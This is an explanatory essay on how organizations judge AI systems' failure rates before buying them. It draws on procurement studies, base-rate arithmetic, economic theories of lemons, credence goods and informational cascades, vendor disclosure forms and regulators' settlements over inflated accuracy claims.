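# How business leaders form beliefs about AI reliability before deploying it

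## Reliability, trust and the people who advise a buyer

Before an organization puts an artificial intelligence (AI) system to work, someone in it has to judge how often the system will go wrong. The system has not yet handled the organization's own cases, so the staff have no record of its mistakes. They must base their estimate on information from the vendor, a published ranking, a consultant, another firm that already uses the system, or sometimes a short trial. A hospital buying software to read X-rays is in this position, and so is a bank buying a chatbot.

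A deployer is an organization that puts an AI system to use, often one it did not build. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study of municipal employees, found that five of the seven cities studied could not develop their own AI. An intermediary is any other party that shapes the deployer's view of a product, such as a vendor, a consultant or an analyst firm. Analyst firms, such as Gartner and Forrester, sell research on technology markets and rank the vendors in them. It is an open question whether the beliefs deployers form from this advice match how often the systems fail.

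### From need to rollout

An insurer might want software to flag suspicious claims because its claims department cannot check everything by hand. The purchase begins when the department's managers ask for help. In the *Role and Influence of the Technology Decision-Maker Survey* (2025) by Foundry, a trade publisher, 31% of business managers took part in defining the need and 24% in choosing the vendor. At this first stage, the outside information is general and comes from vendors' marketing and from reports by analysts or consultants on what AI can do for insurers.

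Technology staff then draw up a shortlist using analyst rankings and calls to other insurers. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, based on a survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers, reports that 94% used AI while buying and that buyers checked its answers with peers, product experts and industry analysts. Forrester sells analyst research, so it has an interest in that last finding.

Next the vendor gives a demonstration, often on cases it has chosen. A careful buyer can ask for more. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists options for hospitals, from an ordinary demonstration to clinical scenarios written by the hospital, usability tests and on-site test deployments. In a pilot, the insurer first sees how the product handles its own claims, though the vendor's engineers may well set up the pilot and help interpret the results. More than 60% of the buyers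 in Forrester's survey paid for some kind of trial, and Forrester (2026) puts the figure at 78% for buyers spending $10 million or more. Only a little over a third planned to move to the full version with the same provider. Price or a change of plan may explain many of the rest, so the figure doesn't show how many products failed their trials.

Procurement, legal and risk staff get involved at the contract stage, when the vendor negotiates over what it will promise in writing. According to Forrester, procurement professionals are decision-makers in 53% of purchases. What these staff look at varies. *Avoiding "shiny objects" and heeding "red flags"* describes a large US hospital system that had about 120 technology projects in planning in 2024. The system judged them on problem statement, scope, strategic alignment, risks, integration with the electronic health record, a priority score, and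 costs against benefits. Failure rate is not a separate criterion, so someone would have to raise it under risks or benefits. Rollout comes last, when a consultant or the vendor's own staff connect the software and train the claims handlers. From then on, the insurer can count failures if someone keeps a record of them.

Public bodies run the steps in a different order. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, list needs assessment, tender specification, supplier evaluation, contracting, acceptance testing and operational monitoring. Demonstrations and prototypes are part of supplier evaluation, but scenario tests with representative users come after the contract, so an agency may commit before its own staff have tried the system for long. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes AI features that skip most of these steps because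 they enter public agencies through cheap purchases, subscriptions and philanthropic donations, none of which triggers a review. In those cases, quite possibly nobody forms a considered view of the failure rate.

Surveys disagree about who makes the final decision on AI spending. In *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), a survey of 306 senior leaders by the analyst firm Verdantix, the chief executive made the final decision on major AI investments at 40% of organizations and the head of information technology at 23%. About 48% had a chief AI officer, but only 4% said that person made the final decision. Futurum, another analyst firm, attributes 25% of the authority to chief technology officers and 11% to chief executives. Futurum asked about AI software tools and infrastructure, while Verdantix asked about major investments. The results may differ because larger purchases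 are decided at higher levels, with the largest going to the board.

Forrester counts 13 internal stakeholders and nine outside participants in an average purchase, and finds that the core buying group doubles from seven to 14 when the product includes generative AI. This complicates any talk of what "the buyer" believes, because the analyst who ran the pilot on 500 claims is rarely the executive who signs, and the analyst's estimate may be summarized several times before it reaches that executive.

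### What a claim of reliability has to contain

Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under the conditions in which people use it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. If any of these is missing, no one can check the claim. If the insurer's vendor promises 95% accuracy without saying whether a flag on an honest claim counts as a failure, the insurer does not know what the 95% means.

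A failure rate is the share of uses in which the system gives a wrong or harmful result, with the kind of failure and the conditions stated. Pan and colleagues mention the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a report Deloitte Australia wrote for the government that cited works that do not exist. Executives hear of such cases, but a story of one wrong answer, without the number of questions the chatbot answered, gives no rate and can push a listener's estimate up or down for no good reason.

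Evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues hold that any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow calls for retesting the affected parts. A pilot from March may be weak evidence about the product in September if the vendor replaced the underlying model in June.

### Why one accuracy figure does not settle the matter

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent, and the tool correctly classifies 95% of both the fraudulent and the honest claims.

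| | Tool flags the claim | Tool passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The tool catches 190 of the 200 frauds. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claims, which adds 490 false alarms. Of its 680 alarms, 190 are true, or 28%, a share called the positive predictive value. Although the tool is "95% accurate", a claims handler who opens a flagged file will find an honest customer nearly three times out of four. A program that never flagged anything would be right on 9,800 of the 10,000 claims, and its vendor could advertise 98% accuracy.

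The 28% depends heavily on how common fraud is. If *p* is the share of positive cases, *s* the tool's accuracy on positives (its sensitivity) and *t* its accuracy on negatives (its specificity), the positive predictive value is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)). With *s* and *t* fixed at 95%, it rises to 68% if one claim in ten is fraudulent and to 95% if half are. So a vendor who tests the tool on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims can truthfully report that 95% of alarms were right, while only 28% will be right when the insurer uses it. For the same reason, *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, advises purchasers to look up the population on which a product's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were measured, and adds that this information may not be readily available.

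Whether 28% is good enough depends on what the alarms are for. If a handler needs ten minutes per alarm, checking all 680 takes about 113 hours, or 36 minutes for each fraud found. Many insurers would gladly accept that. If each alarm instead sent a patient for a biopsy, the 490 needless biopsies and ten missed cancers would be much more serious.

An average success rate also leaves out whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four properties: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the input or surroundings, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure causes. It measures consistency of outcome by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p* for that task, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Two systems can each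 be right 90% of the time and still score differently. One that always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten scores 1. One that has a 90% chance of success on every task has a score that tends to 0.64 over many runs. A deployer can learn which ten tasks to keep away from the first system, but somebody has to check all of the second system's work because it could fail on any task.

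Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose quickly over that time, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and hardly any on open-ended assistant tasks. These results come from only two benchmarks, and the overall reliability score depends on how one weights its parts.

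A newer test with a different design points to the same conclusion. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues built the set from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so neither figure carries over to ordinary office work. The gap between the figures is more useful to a buyer, because a demonstration usually shows a single try.

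### Believing, relying and buying

A belief about a failure rate is calibrated when it matches the rate measured later. The idea comes from research on autopilots, factory controls and other automation. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. Some researchers covered in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describe calibration in terms of perceived and actual performance, which is easier to check.

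The insurer can trust the same tool too much or too little. An executive who takes "95% accurate" to mean that 95 in 100 flagged claims are fraudulent trusts it far too much. A colleague who rejects the tool on learning that 72% of its alarms are false may trust it too little, since 28 in 100 flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with two in 100 claims picked at random. People have long made both errors with technology other than AI. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They describe a third problem, poor resolution, in which large differences between systems produce only small differences in trust. A board that assumes AI is about equally good everywhere has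 this problem even if its estimate is right on average.

Lee and See describe a chain from belief to reliance. Beliefs shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior (reliance) if time, workload and other constraints allow. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They also point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as a claims handler with 200 files and one afternoon might. Automation bias is a form of over-reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. For example, the claims handler might close a file because the software passed it, despite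 having a forged invoice on the desk.

The people who buy an AI tool are often not the people who use it, so a hospital can buy a product that its doctors ignore. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an organization's choice to procure a tool, a professional's choice to consult it regularly, and how often that professional then replaces a first judgement with the tool's. In 16 interviews across medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, Yu and colleagues found that people weighed legal liability, risk to their reputation and changes in workload as well as their view of the model. They also heard that some clinicians struggle to tell a good model from a poor one, and concluded that adoption may rest on faulty beliefs about capability.

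A purchase is weak evidence of what the buyer believed. A company may buy a system it thinks mediocre because the price is low or a rival has one, or turn down a system it thinks excellent because its lawyers object. Usage figures are not much better evidence. Researchers also have trouble separating belief from behavior. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the system's predictions.

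### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys and interviews reach the right people and record the beliefs that executives are willing to state. But a respondent who reports "high confidence" in a product gives no number that anyone can later compare with its failure rate.

Experiments can show causes because a researcher changes one thing, such as the accuracy that participants see, and measures the effect on their trust or reliance. But the participants are seldom executives. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Accepting or rejecting a single recommendation on a screen is also rather different from approving a contract.

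Validation studies measure how often a system fails. The most useful are external validations, in which people other than the makers test the system on data or in places that were not used to develop it. These studies usually leave out what buyers expected. Vendor documents partly fill that gap by recording what the seller told the market, but they don't show how much of it a given buyer read or believed. Audits and case histories sometimes compare what was promised with what happened for a single purchase, but audited purchases are unlikely to be typical.

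Few studies measure both how reliable executives expect an AI system to be and how often it fails. A direct test would compare an executive's written estimate of failures before rollout with a count afterwards, using the same definition of failure for both. Most comparisons instead have to combine separate bodies of work on what buyers heard or said and on what independent testers found.

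## Why buyers rely on the judgement of others

An executive who estimated an AI system's failure rate before rollout would rely mostly on other people's judgement. This can be sensible. To measure how often a fraud tool fails, an insurer needs past claims that it knows to be fraudulent or legitimate, staff who can design and run a test, and enough time before it signs the contract. Cities that lack the ability to build AI would probably also struggle to test systems built by others.

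Cost is another reason to ask a specialist. Suppose a thorough test costs $100,000 and 200 insurers are considering the same product. If each runs its own test, they spend $20 million to learn much the same thing. A specialist could run the test once, sell the result to each insurer for $1,000 and take in twice what the test cost. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of ratings and report cards, makes the same point about certifiers. It adds that a certifier may have more expertise and can pool the experience of many customers, and that personal experience is of limited use for things people rarely buy, such as open heart surgery. An insurer that replaces its claims software every eight years also has little experience of its own to draw on.

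The specialist's result still has to hold for the buyer's own cases, and it may not. One fraud tool's alarms were right 95% of the time on a balanced test set but 28% of the time in use. Both the specialist and the vendor also need a reason to report honestly.

### When the seller knows more than the buyer

Economists use the term information asymmetry when a seller knows more about quality than the buyer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how this can drive good products out of a market. An owner who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is a "lemon", or bad car. A buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

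The same thing can happen with three fraud tools, sold in equal numbers to insurers who cannot tell them apart.

| Tool | Yearly value to an insurer | Yearly cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Middling | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| Poor | $100,000 | $60,000 |

An insurer that can't tell the three tools apart will pay at most their average value, $200,000. The good tool costs more than that to supply, so its vendor leaves. The other two are worth $150,000 on average, which is less than the middling tool costs to supply, so its vendor leaves too. Only the poor tool remains, even though all three were worth more to insurers than they cost to supply.

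In Akerlof's own example, no cars sell. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a buyer values any car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price *p* (up to 2), owners offer only cars of quality *p* or lower, so the average quality is *p*/2. A buyer values the average car at 3*p*/4, which is always less than the price.

Akerlof's account, in which sellers withdraw good products from the market, fits software imperfectly. Most of the cost of a reliable product comes before the first sale, in data and testing, so a vendor with a good product has little reason to withdraw it. Vendors are more likely to spend less on reliability in the first place. Akerlof explains why: when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group.

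Akerlof also describes how markets respond to the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying it. Licences certify a minimum level of skill. Merchants who can recognize quality and vouch for it can earn up to the difference between what buyers would pay and what owners would accept. On this account, a consultant or analyst firm is a merchant of sorts, and buyers pay for its judgement because it is scarce.

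### Failures that nobody sees

A brand or a guarantee pushes a seller to maintain quality only if customers notice when the product fails. Shoppers can inspect clothes before paying for them, and they learn about a wine by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added a third category, credence goods, whose quality customers may be unable to judge even after buying them. Car repair is a typical case, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

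Some credence goods have qualities that are expensive to check after the purchase. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, also traces this problem to Darby and Karni. The insurer's fraud tool has this problem with the frauds it misses. Handlers open every flagged claim, so they soon discover the false alarms, but nobody opens the 9,320 claims that the tool passed, so the ten frauds among them go undetected. Even if the insurer checked a random 500 of those claims, it would more likely than not find none of the ten. A vendor could please its customers by making the tool raise fewer alarms, and the handlers would see an improvement even though more fraud got through.

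With other credence goods, customers don't know what they need and rely on the seller to tell them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways an expert can exploit this: selling too little treatment, selling too much, and charging for work not done. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to have one of seven major operations. A consultant who advises an insurer on whether it needs AI, and would earn fees for installing it, has the same incentive to sell too much.

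In one model of expert services, experts behave honestly if customers are alike, if splitting diagnosis from treatment is so wasteful that a customer stays with one expert, and if the customer can either verify which treatment the expert provided or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Clients for AI projects differ a good deal, so the first condition is doubtful for them. Many countries keep doctors and pharmacies separate to remove the incentive to overprescribe, and an insurer buying AI can likewise take its advice from a firm that does no installation work.

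### Why vendors don't simply publish their error rates

Good vendors lose money when buyers mistake them for bad ones, so they have a reason to prove their quality. Suppose four vendors sell tools that fail in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of cases. A buyer who knows these rates, but not which vendor has which, assumes the average, 5%, for each. The 2% vendor therefore publishes its figure. The average among the silent vendors is now 6%, so the 4% vendor publishes, and then the 6% vendor does. The last vendor stays silent, but buyers can infer that its rate is 8%. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked, a buyer could learn every failure rate without running a test or hiring anyone.

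Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of the unraveling result for a salesman who may hide facts but cannot misstate them. The result depends on a buyer who assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavorable. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling, and several seem unlikely to hold for AI. One is that quality lies on a single scale, but a fraud tool can be good at avoiding false alarms and bad at catching fraud. Another is that vendors know their own quality, but a vendor may never have tested its tool on claims like the insurer's. A vendor with bad results can then keep quiet and look like one that never ran the test. Buyers must also read silence as bad news, and Dranove and Jin suggest that hospital patients stubbornly believe their own providers are above average.

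Even a vendor with good results may not publish them. If it publishes a 2% failure rate this year, buyers will expect next year's figure too, and a model update may have made it worse by then. A law requiring sellers to disclose every test doesn't fully solve this, because it gives them a reason to run fewer tests. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects.

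Milgrom's second result, which may be the most useful to someone watching a sales presentation, is that a salesman reports the most favorable facts when the buyer can take in only a few. Suppose a vendor has run 20 tests, with accuracies of 80%, 81% and so on up to 99%, and has room for three on a slide. The slide shows 97%, 98% and 99%, which are all true, but the average over the 20 tests is 89.5%. A buyer who reasons like the one in Milgrom's model will assume that every missing result is 97% or lower. If the buyer instead takes the slide as typical, he will expect 2% errors and get more than 10%. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, which also tests the lemons theory in a laboratory, that AI suppliers can do this by promoting favorable benchmarks and under-reporting limitations.

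An independent certifier could publish all 20 results, but sellers often pay the certifier. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which may encourage generous ratings. More competition among certifiers can inflate ratings further. If three honest certifiers each make random errors and the seller publishes only the best rating, published ratings will be too high on average. Dranove and Jin also review a model in which certifiers inflate ratings more when more customers take them at face value. Other research they review suggests that people discount an adviser's opinion too little after the adviser admits a conflict of interest.

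A certifier that sells only to buyers has less reason to please sellers, but it may struggle to make money because buyers can often infer its ratings without paying. For example, diners who see a long line outside a well-reviewed restaurant don't need to buy the guidebook.

### Following the firms that went first

Judging quality by popularity can go wrong even when everyone involved is intelligent and honest. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to copy earlier choices, regardless of their own information.

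Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be good or bad, and any firm's private test gives the right answer 70% of the time. Two firms test the system, get positive results and adopt it. A third firm sees the adoptions but not the test results, and its own test is negative. It can infer that the first two tests were positive. One of them cancels its own negative result, and the other leaves the odds at 70% in favor:

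0.7² × 0.3 / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 0.7

So the third firm adopts against its own evidence. The fourth firm realizes that the third would have adopted whatever its own evidence showed, and so learns nothing from its choice. The fourth firm therefore faces the same two informative adoptions, makes the same calculation and adopts, as does every firm after it.

If the system is bad, the first two firms both adopt it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). When the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next pair starts afresh. Over a long line of firms, a bad system gets a permanent run of adoptions about 16% of the time. These figures assume that a firm with evenly balanced evidence follows its own test. Bikhchandani and colleagues have it toss a coin instead, which makes the second adoption less informative. The third firm's estimate of the chance that the system is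 good then falls to 57%, still enough to adopt, and the first two firms both adopt a bad system 19.5% of the time.

Firms learn less from each other's decisions than from each other's test results. Nine firms that shared their results and followed the majority would be right 90% of the time, and each additional pair of firms would raise that figure. Firms that see only each other's decisions settle on the right answer about 84% of the time, even if there are a thousand of them. A vendor's list of 200 satisfied insurers may therefore provide no more information than the first two insurers' tests.

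Real customer lists may well contain less information than firms have in the model. Firms in the model see rejections as well as adoptions, but vendors don't advertise the customers who tried the product and declined. The model also treats each firm's test as independent. If the first two insurers both relied on the vendor's demonstration, their positive results are closer to one independent result than two.

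If the best-informed firm decides first whether to deploy an AI system, the second firm defers to it and the others follow, so the whole industry relies on one firm's test. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that later firms would do better if the first firm were slightly less well informed than they are, because the second firm would then use its own evidence. A large bank with a respected data science team could therefore leave its smaller rivals knowing less than if an ordinary bank had gone first.

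Talking to other buyers can fix some of this. When firms see each other's results as well as their decisions, a long enough run of bad results changes their behavior. An insurer calling a reference customer therefore has reason to ask what the customer's test found and how many claims it covered. If the insurer asks "Are you happy with it?", it mostly learns what the customer decided. A later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, concludes that watching others can either pool information efficiently or stop learning altogether.

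### Copying for respectability

Firms in a cascade copy others to learn whether the product works, but sociologists have long suspected that organizations also copy each other for reasons that have little to do with performance. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) named three mechanisms that make organizations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from politics and the need to appear legitimate. Mimetic pressure is the tendency to copy others when the right course is uncertain. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry similar ideas from one employer to the next. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of WNET, a New York public television station that relied on government funds and felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. The article adds that consulting firms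 also exert pressure.

An insurer could face all three pressures at once. Its board asks why it has no AI strategy, its closest rival has just announced one, and its new head of claims ran an AI project at a previous job. None of this requires anyone to have an opinion about the tool's failure rate. Under this theory, a buyer can learn from the number of adopters what the industry considers respectable, but very little about whether the tool catches fraud.

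Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an economic model by Scharfstein and Stein in which managers imitate an earlier manager to improve their reputation for ability. Imitation also offers protection from blame, because an executive whose product fails has made an understandable mistake if everyone else bought it too, but has to explain the choice if the product was obscure.

In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) studied the consulting firms, management gurus, business press and business schools that supply management ideas. He defined a management fashion as a passing collective belief that some technique is at the forefront of management progress. In his account, suppliers compete to be the first to sense what managers are beginning to want, develop rhetoric that presents it as progress, and spread that rhetoric to managers. He did not think they force fashions on gullible managers.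 Suppliers who are slow lose their standing as fashion setters.

This makes a consultant less useful to an executive as a second opinion. If the consultant became enthusiastic about AI by sensing what executives wanted, the consultant is partly repeating the executive's own view, and their agreement adds little evidence. However, the theory concerns belief in a technique in general. A consultant who follows fashion on whether insurers need AI may still know which of two fraud tools breaks down more often. Abrahamson, replying to critics in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996), also objected to reading the theory as being only about psychological weakness.

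### Promises that help to make themselves true

All of these theories treat quality as something fixed that buyers guess well or badly. Researchers in the sociology of expectations argue that the guesses can change the technology. Pollock and Williams, who studied Gartner as a maker of such expectations, review this work in *The business of expectations* (2010). The field's standard example is Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that microchips would keep growing more powerful at a steady rate. Chip makers believed it, funded research on that assumption, and so helped make it come true.

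A new technology needs money, allies and customers before it works well, and promises attract them. Pollock and Williams cite Geels and Smit, who argue that innovators set early promises high to attract sponsors and win protection for the work. Innovators may therefore know that their promises are inflated. An AI vendor, for example, might reason that once enough insurers sign up, their corrected claims will supply the data to make the tool as accurate as advertised.

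The vendor may even be right, but its promise can lower the failure rate only of next year's product, not of the version the insurer installs this year. Pollock and Williams themselves object to the idea that any prediction will come true if enough people believe it, since it ignores what the prediction contains and the work that went into it. They also point out that people can hold a forecaster to account more easily for a short-term assessment than for a distant one. For example, an insurer can check whether a product fails on 3% of its claims this quarter, but nobody is likely to be penalised for saying that the product "will transform insurance within a decade".

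Belief in a tool can also make its results worse. Pollock and Williams borrow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of counter-performativity, in which people's use of an economic theory makes markets behave less as the theory describes. Something similar could happen if insurers became so confident in fraud tools that they dismissed the handlers who catch the tools' mistakes.

### How buyers should react to bad news

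The theories differ most clearly on what happens when new evidence counts against a popular product. In a cascade, adoption is fragile because every later adopter relies on the evidence of the first two firms, however many have adopted since. A single public test as reliable as a firm's private one can therefore change the next firm's decision. In the example above, a published negative result cancels one of the two early positives. If the next firm's own test is also negative, its evidence is evenly balanced, so it follows its own test and declines.

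When firms copy each other for legitimacy, adoption should become harder to reverse over time. In the institutional theory that grew out of DiMaggio and Powell's article, the pressure to conform increases as a practice spreads. An executive who bought a tool to avoid blame has little reason to drop it because a university has published a poor result. If the executive is alone in dropping a fraud-detection tool, for example, and fraud then rises, the blame is personal. Dropping it is safer after a respected rival or a regulator has moved first, and many firms may then do so together. A sudden fall in adoption is therefore weak evidence that firms have learned something about the tool, unless one also knows what triggered the fall.

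Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a broken cascade may explain why growers in a New Mexico village adopted a hybrid corn and then abandoned it. The corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of the village's 84 growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. Ordinary experience explains the reversal just as well, since anyone who grew the corn could taste it. An insurer cannot as easily notice the frauds its tool has missed.

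Contracts also make it harder to tell why a firm bought a tool. A firm locked in for three years will keep a bad product for three years whatever its motive, and retraining staff on a replacement costs money too. The firm's behaviour in the meantime is more informative. If it bought the tool because it thought others had learned something about it, it should want to rerun its own test when a bad result appears, and to hear what other users have found. If it wanted protection from blame, it will be more interested in whether its rivals are renewing.

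## What vendors tell buyers about error rates

In theory, a vendor with a low failure rate should want to publish it, and buyers should be suspicious of vendors that stay silent. The AI FactSheet, a form for vendors written by the GovAI Coalition, offers a way to see whether vendors share this information. A group of US state and local governments formed the coalition in 2023. The form's 23 open-ended questions cover topics that include how the vendor measures performance and how well the product currently scores. The coalition keeps completed forms in a public registry of AI products.

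*Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. It also draws on about 20 hours of interviews with nine people who work for vendors and ten who work for public agencies.

### What vendors write on the form

Two of the researchers separately scored the answers on a three-point scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, then settled their disagreements by discussion. On performance, an answer scores 1 if it contains only reassurance or nothing about testing. It scores 2 if it contains some information, such as a result without a method. It scores 3 only if it includes the method, the results, who ran the tests, and when the vendor updates and retests the product.

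Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a metric, such as word error rate. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a city could not repeat a test or use it to compare two products. No answer about performance got the top score of 3, whereas 16 of the 39 vendors got the top score for explaining what their products were for.

Even the vendor answers that include numbers are hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city cannot tell from this what counted as accurate, who wrote the questions or how many there were. Another vendor, which sells a chatbot for office staff, reported that 79.5% of the chatbot's responses were correct and addressed the specific question, against a target of 90%. Kuehnert and colleagues gave this vendor's answer a 2. They gave a 1 to the vendor of a similar chatbot,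 which claimed "high accuracy" based on internal tests and customer feedback.

A hurried official comparing the two chatbots might well prefer the one that claims "high accuracy" over the one that published 79.5%, because the published figure means being wrong about one time in five. Unraveling depends on buyers who count a missing figure against the vendor. If enough officials read the forms in a hurry, publishing the figure was a mistake for the vendor, and it may leave the figure out next time.

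When asked about performance, some vendors cited a business benefit. One reported a 70% to 90% reduction in the time staff spent writing reports. That may be true and useful for a city to know, but it doesn't measure how many errors the reports contain, and finding those errors can take longer than writing the report.

### Why vendors leave the figures out

Marketing is one reason, because the registry is public and a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor spoke of wanting to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also worried about legal risk and competitors. Public-records laws can force an agency to release what a vendor writes to it, and one vendor feared that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another said it would not disclose its methods because they were its competitive edge. Many vendors also build on models made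 by companies such as OpenAI and can't find out how those companies trained them.

These reasons explain some of the gaps better than others. A vendor that cannot see the underlying model's training data can still test its own chatbot on 500 residents' questions and count the wrong answers. Publishing the count would not reveal its prompts or methods, but it would give rivals a number to quote and customers something to complain about if the product later did worse.

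Buyers do not always press vendors for error rates. A finance specialist in one city's management office told Kuehnert and colleagues that how the product solves the problem mattered, and that the technical side was of no interest. The coalition reviews the forms mainly for completeness. Agencies often lack staff who could interpret a detailed answer, so vendors have even less reason to write one.

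The vendors in this sample volunteered for an effort to make AI purchases more transparent, so vendors in general may disclose less. But a vendor might share more with a serious customer under a confidentiality agreement than on a form its competitors can read.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the forms are still useful for starting a conversation. One vendor, asked when its product performs poorly, replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". An agency could then describe its own use and ask for results under those conditions. A privacy specialist in a large city recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer as a "gotcha". The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and suggest combining them with independent audits, pilots and the experience of other agencies.

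The interviews are good evidence that some vendors and officials value the forms in this way, but weaker evidence that agencies learn a failure rate through the conversations, because the researchers did not follow individual purchases to see what vendors disclosed later.

### Claims that regulators challenged

Consumer protection cases are a useful record of the numbers vendors give, because a regulator has to set out what the company told its customers. They are a biased sample, since regulators look for bad claims. The cases below ended in settlements, so no court weighed the evidence at trial.

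The most precise claim came from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes for hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model generates. According to the law firm WilmerHale's article *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the state alleged that such claims led four major Texas hospitals to give Pieces their patients' data. The Texas Attorney General found the metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. Some sellers of legal research tools promised no hallucinations at all.

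Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, obtained Pieces' account of its method. The company picks clinical summaries at random, and a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews and corrects the flagged summaries. This sensibly saves physicians' time, but the physician never sees errors that the second AI misses. If the second AI catches half of the severe hallucinations, the true rate is twice the measured one. A buyer would also want to know how many summaries the company checked. Even if it found no severe hallucinations, it would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000.

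Pieces also said that the industry has no standard for classifying the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries. That is a fair defense of having to invent its own scale, but it also means that a hospital can't interpret the rate without the company's definition of "severe", or compare it with a rival's rate.

The settlement imposed no fine. For five years, Pieces must explain what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It must also disclose known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products. Pan and colleagues think every reliability claim needs roughly this information, but hospitals got a right to it only after the state investigated.

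Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's notice *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from generative AI programs, but testing showed that the underlying model correctly classified non-academic AI-generated text about 53% of the time. A buyer who believed the claim would have expected about two errors in 100 such texts, but the model would have made about 47, close to the 50 expected from random guessing.

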